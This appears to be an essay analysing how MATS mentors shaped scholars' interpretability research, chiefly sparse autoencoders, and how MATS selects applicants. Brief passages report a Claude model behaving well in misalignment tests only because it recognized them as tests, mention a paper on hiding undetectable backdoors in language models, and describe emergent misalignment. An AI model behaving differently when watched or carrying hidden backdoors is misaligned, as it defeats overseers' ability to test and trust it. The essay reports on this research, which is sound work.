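|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Circuits, then SAEs from autumn 2023 | New kinds of SAE, tests of SAEs, hallucination, refusal | 5 of 6 |
| Sharkey | SAEs from 2022, bilinear layers | End-to-end SAEs, SAEs as compression, bilinear layers | 2 of 3 |
| Garriga-Alonso | Finding circuits, testing explanations | Known circuits, tests of circuits, Mamba, Sokoban | 0 of 4 |

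Half of the 22 interpretability papers from these cohorts were about SAEs. If the SAE papers had been spread among the 22 at random, there would have been about a 7% chance that at least five of Nanda's six were about SAEs, and about a 5% chance that none of Garriga-Alonso's four were. These figures overstate the evidence, because some papers share authors and the two mentors were singled out only after the results were known. The count also leaves out the SAE benchmark on Garriga-Alonso's list.

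The three streams shared a program, a city and a published literature, but they had different mentors, who attracted and accepted different people. General enthusiasm for SAEs therefore can't fully explain why Nanda's scholars took them up so much more than Garriga-Alonso's. But the comparison can't separate the effects of the different things a mentor does, such as teaching, suggesting ideas and selecting scholars. MATS told applicants for Winter 2024-25 that mentors "vary considerably" in their influence on project choices, so the main cause may differ from one stream to the next.

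### One stream, two kinds of SAE project

Can Rager, one of Nanda's scholars, seems to have brought his topic with him. He had worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a paper about finding circuits made of SAE latents, before he joined the stream in Summer 2024, according to his MATS profile, *Can Rager*. That paper introduced a task called SHIFT, in which a person looks through the latents that a classifier relies on and disables those unrelated to its job. For example, a classifier meant to recognize nurses might rely partly on words that reveal a person's sex.

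At MATS, Rager and Karvonen worked with Nanda and Samuel Marks to turn SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. They had a language model, rather than a person, choose the latents, and they added a second test of how well an SAE separates similar concepts. Rager and Karvonen also began SAE Bench, a larger set of tests, that summer.

Kissane and Krzyzanowski had worked on an idea of Nanda's, but this project grew out of a paper that a scholar had already worked on. Nanda may have influenced it mainly by accepting Rager. Both papers present SAE projects and list Nanda as last author, so a reader couldn't tell from the papers alone that the projects had started so differently.

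### Two streams, nearly the same idea

Scholars with different mentors sometimes had nearly the same idea. In Summer 2024, Bussmann and Leask in Nanda's stream and Ayonrinde in Sharkey's all tried to improve the TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Its weakness is that it uses the same number of latents for every token, however complicated the token is.

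A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent activations on each token. Bussmann and Leask's version, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, with an average of k per token. Suppose k is 2 and an SAE has four latents, with activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0 on one token and 2, 1, 0 and 0 on another. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first and only 2 for the second. They found that BatchTopK consistently gave better reconstructions than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

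Ayonrinde described the problem as dividing a fixed budget of activations among tokens and latents. His Mutual Choice SAE divides the budget freely, as BatchTopK does. He also proposed a Feature Choice SAE, which limits how many tokens each latent can fire on.

The two mentors probably didn't assign such similar projects independently. The scholars could have influenced each other, since they were in the same cohort and people from both streams worked together on meta-SAEs. Or the weakness of TopK may have been obvious to anyone who used it. Either way, a mentor can lead a scholar to work on SAEs without choosing which improvement the scholar tries.

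Sharkey's influence is easier to see in the questions his scholars asked. MATS's *Michael Pearce* describes three lines of work by one of them: designing more interpretable networks, meta-SAEs, and using description length to choose an SAE's settings. All three are close to topics on Sharkey's list for applicants.

The third became a paper by Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, who treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else and look for one that is both accurate and short. The usual measures instead favor SAEs that are extremely large and sparse.

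A sparser SAE can need more bits to describe an activation. Naming one latent out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, and naming one out of 65,536 takes 16. So a small SAE that uses three latents for an activation needs 30 bits, while a large one that uses two needs 32, ignoring the bits needed to record how strongly each latent fired. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the best features were substantial line segments, rather than tiny fragments or whole memorized digits.

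### The planned cut in interpretability

After the Winter 2023-24 program, Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS had too much mechanistic interpretability, which had featured in 37% of talks. They wanted to shift some of that share to evaluations, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) and control (ways to use AI safely even if it is untrustworthy).

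Kidd later gave targets for Summer 2024. Interpretability would fall from 44% of scholar research to 35%, while oversight and control would rise from 17% to 27%. Evaluations and demonstrations, which Rocket and colleagues had also hoped to expand, would fall from 18% to 17%.

MATS doesn't seem to have published interpretability's actual share that summer. One mentor counted 11 of 39 mentors (28%) as working on mechanistic interpretability, compared with about 8 of 23 (35%) the previous winter. That suggests some reduction, but the count doesn't account for differences in the size of mentors' streams.

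The 13 interpretability papers counted earlier from MATS's Summer 2024 list name 20 scholars, out of about 90 in the cohort. Even without the two scholars on the refusal paper, who may belong to the previous winter's cohort, at least a fifth of the cohort worked on interpretability. The real share was probably higher, since the count leaves out many scholars' work, so these papers don't show whether MATS met its target.

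Even if MATS met the target, the number of interpretability scholars probably didn't fall. In the winter, 44% of 63 scholars was about 28 people, while 35% of 90 is about 32. So MATS could reduce interpretability's share without making any mentor's stream smaller.

The decline is clearer in Winter 2024-25. According to MATS, interpretability researchers made up 28% of mentor applicants and 18% of accepted mentors, and they received 23% of the scholars. If each field's share of scholars had matched its share of mentor applicants, interpretability would have had 21 or 22 scholars instead of 18.

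Comparing 23% with 44% from a year earlier is risky, because the older figure is based on scholars' research and the newer one on their mentors. A scholar who studied a model's internals under an oversight mentor would have counted towards interpretability in the older figure but not in the newer one. Still, the drop from 28 to 18 is large enough that the number of interpretability scholars probably did fall, even though the cohort grew from 63 to 77.

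The most likely explanation is that MATS and its advisors preferred other mentors, either because they wanted less interpretability or because they thought the particular applicants were weaker. Lack of money is an unlikely cause, because MATS wrote when applications opened that it was not short of funding for that winter, although it had been a year earlier. The field's mentors had not lost interest either.

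Other changes gave each accepted mentor more influence. The typical scholar shared a mentor with one other scholar in Summer 2024 and with two others the following winter. When streams are larger, one mentor's taste affects more people, even if the field as a whole has fewer places.

### Nanda's change of mind

Nanda's stream can be compared over time because his selection methods changed much less than his opinion of SAEs. In 2025 he still chose people through a research task, a training period and a two-week sprint. His last four cohorts had included 33 scholars, about eight each, so the stream's size was also fairly steady.

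Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority that year. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk probably from late 2025, he said the team had spent most of 2024 on them. It first tried to improve scores for how well an SAE could reconstruct a model's activations in an interpretable way. He didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

The team then tried using SAEs for practical tasks. Nanda found them quite good at suggesting explanations for behavior that researchers didn't understand. But when he already knew which concept he wanted to detect or change, simpler methods such as linear probes and steering vectors did better. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior.

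He gave an example from Anthropic to show how useful simple methods can be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed perfectly behaved in tests for misalignment, but only because it recognized that they were tests. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, so they could test it properly.

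Nanda now wanted researchers to start with a problem that matters for safety and find a related task they could use to measure progress. He still let them explore out of curiosity, but usually for only about two weeks before they had to look for a task that would show whether they had found anything real and useful.

Some of the evidence against SAEs came from MATS scholars. In Summer 2024, Eoin Farrell and Yeu-Tong Lau worked with Conmy on using SAEs to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. Setting the relevant latents to zero didn't work, but giving them negative values removed some of the knowledge. When Farrell and Lau tried to remove several topics at once, the side effects were at least as bad as those of an existing method.

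Bussmann, Leask and their colleagues questioned whether SAE latents were basic units. By August 2025, Nanda was citing his scholars' work on fundamental problems with SAEs as one of his stream's successes. He may have led scholars to SAEs, and their results may then have helped change his mind about them.

The simpler methods also came partly from MATS. A mentor quoted by Rocket and colleagues credited an earlier cohort with "the whole line of steering vectors." In Nanda's own stream, the paper on refusal did not use SAEs. MATS lists 389 citations for that paper, about three times the combined total for his three SAE papers from the same summer. Many things affect citations, but he almost certainly noticed how much attention the simpler approach had received.

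### His new call for applicants

In August 2025, Nanda told applicants that his interests had changed a fair bit. He had become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering models. He preferred "model biology," the study of a model's high-level properties, and applied interpretability, which uses the field's tools for practical purposes. He still considered SAEs useful, but warned that people could easily waste effort on them when a simpler method would do.

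This time he also gave applicants a long list of suggested problems. He was open to any application that showed strong research skill, but was more excited by those that matched his interests. He described his main role as lending scholars his research taste while they developed their own, which included helping them choose a problem. Applicants therefore had a clearer idea of what he wanted to supervise and more reason to propose it.

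His scholars' work also changed. He highlighted early results from his Summer 2025 stream on reasoning models and on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also behaves badly in other ways. The comparison with the SAE papers of 2024 is uneven because he picked the 2025 examples himself and may have wanted to show future applicants his new interests.

Prior interests are unlikely to explain the whole change, because five of Nanda's eight scholars that summer had little experience in mechanistic interpretability. These beginners may have been drawn to particular topics, but few can have been committed to one method. Nanda's advice, teaching and choice of problems probably had a large effect on them.

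However, new developments could have changed the topics even without Nanda. Researchers first described emergent misalignment in 2025, so nobody could have proposed a project on it in the 2023 sprint, and reasoning models were also fairly new. But researchers elsewhere were still trying to improve SAEs in 2026, when Jin, Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy for feature splitting and absorption. Nanda's scholars were therefore not simply following a field-wide move away from SAEs.

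His influence also reached other streams. In Summer 2025, five people who took part in his training but didn't continue with him found other mentors at MATS. He also helped eight to ten of those who didn't continue turn their sprint projects into papers. If this also happened in Winter 2023-24, some scholars in other streams may have learned about SAEs from him. Comparing his stream with others would then underestimate his effect, because he would have influenced both groups.

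### What applicants already wanted

Mentors and scholars could also have been responding to the same outside events. In 2024, interpretability was the most popular field among 54 potential mentors and among the 1,331 applicants, so mentors who wanted to supervise it would often have found scholars who already wanted to study it.

The survey can't show when that interest began. MATS collected the answers in 2024, after *Towards Monosemanticity* had come out and many Winter 2023-24 scholars had presented interpretability research. Kidd's figures also don't separate SAEs from other interpretability work, so people who wanted to study circuits would have been counted together with people who wanted to train SAEs.

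The best baseline is the last cohort to finish before that paper appeared. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a fifth of that cohort's final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, well below the field's share of talks the following winter. SAEs could have made the whole field more attractive, including to people who then chose another method. But new mentors could have caused some of the growth even without SAEs.

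Mentors and scholars can share an interest without the mentor having influenced the scholar. Suppose half of all mentors and half of all scholars independently became enthusiastic about SAEs. If MATS paired them at random, a quarter of the pairs would share that enthusiasm. If they could choose each other based on shared interests, the share could approach half.

SAE projects are more informative when they come from streams with no obvious commitment to the method. In Summer 2024, the scholar Anish Mudide wrote a paper on training SAEs more efficiently. Christian Schroeder de Witt was last author of that paper and of one by three other scholars, on hiding backdoors in language models so well that testers can't trigger them. If he supervised both projects, he probably didn't direct all his scholars towards SAEs. Mudide or one of his three other co-authors may have proposed the topic.

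Mudide's Switch SAE splits a large dictionary among several smaller SAEs and sends each activation to only one of them. With 16 small SAEs of 4,096 latents each, the dictionary would have 65,536 latents, but the SAE would only have to choose where to send each activation and compute 4,096 latents for it. With the same amount of compute, Mudide and his co-authors got a substantially better balance of accuracy and sparsity. They wanted to make SAEs practical for the largest models, and anyone following the field in 2024 could have seen the need for that.

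People outside MATS also took up SAEs after October 2023, including the LASR team that named absorption, though its supervisor had been in Nanda's stream. Ge and colleagues, who also used SAEs on the "Mary and John" task, are a better comparison because they have no known connection to MATS.

General enthusiasm can explain much of the growth in SAE research after *Towards Monosemanticity*, so the differences between streams are better evidence of mentors' influence than the growth is.

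### Central review in 2026

Until recently, mentors could favor people who shared their interests from the start of the review. In Summer 2026, MATS reviewed all applications centrally for the first time, except those in Nanda's separate process, after introducing some central review the previous winter. It received about 2,200 applications and used language models to grade them. About 600 people reached the final stage, where they chose which streams to apply to. The streams then ranked them, and about 120 received offers.

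MATS tested how well its central score predicted the streams' choices. Across the whole pool, applicants ranked by at least one stream outscored those ranked by none about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among finalists, the figure was only 68%. Some of this drop was inevitable, because MATS had already removed most of the low scorers. But the lower figure leaves a good deal of room for other factors in mentors' choices, which could include shared taste as well as experience, interviews or luck.

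Mentors may still be able to choose like-minded people after the central screen. Suppose 100 people apply to a stream and ten share the mentor's taste. If 27% of applicants reach the final stage, and taste doesn't affect who gets through, two or three of the ten will remain on average. A mentor with two places could fill both with like-minded people, though one with fewer applicants might have none left who share their taste.

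MATS's analysis also shows how hard it is to predict which scholars a mentor will value. In three earlier cohorts, a programming test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. MATS reports that everything it measured in applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in those ratings, but the figures for individual cohorts were 8%, 34% and 26%, so one was well above that limit.

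Shared taste could account for some of the unexplained variation, but the ratings can't show how much. Mentors who rated a scholar highly in one respect tended to rate that scholar highly in every respect. A mentor who liked a scholar's choice of problem might therefore have given higher marks for technical skill too. Average ratings barely changed over four cohorts, and partial central review in the last of them brought no visible improvement. When MATS wrote its analysis in May 2026, it had no ratings yet for the first fully centralized cohort.

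For the Winter 2027 cohort, MATS made research taste part of its central tests for applicants in the empirical track. Such a test can measure whether someone recognizes a good experiment, but it is less suited to finding people who are excited by the same questions as a particular mentor, which is what Nanda meant by shared taste. Mentors can still look for shared taste themselves by asking for a research proposal, as Sharkey did, or by holding interviews or setting work tests before they rank applicants. MATS then matches mentors and applicants using both groups' rankings.

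Central review therefore probably weakens selection for shared taste only slightly, mostly at the early stages. The review didn't affect Nanda's stream in Summer 2026, and Garriga-Alonso's stream dropped out of that round, so the new system can't yet show whether the two streams would still attract such different projects if MATS screened their applicants the same way.
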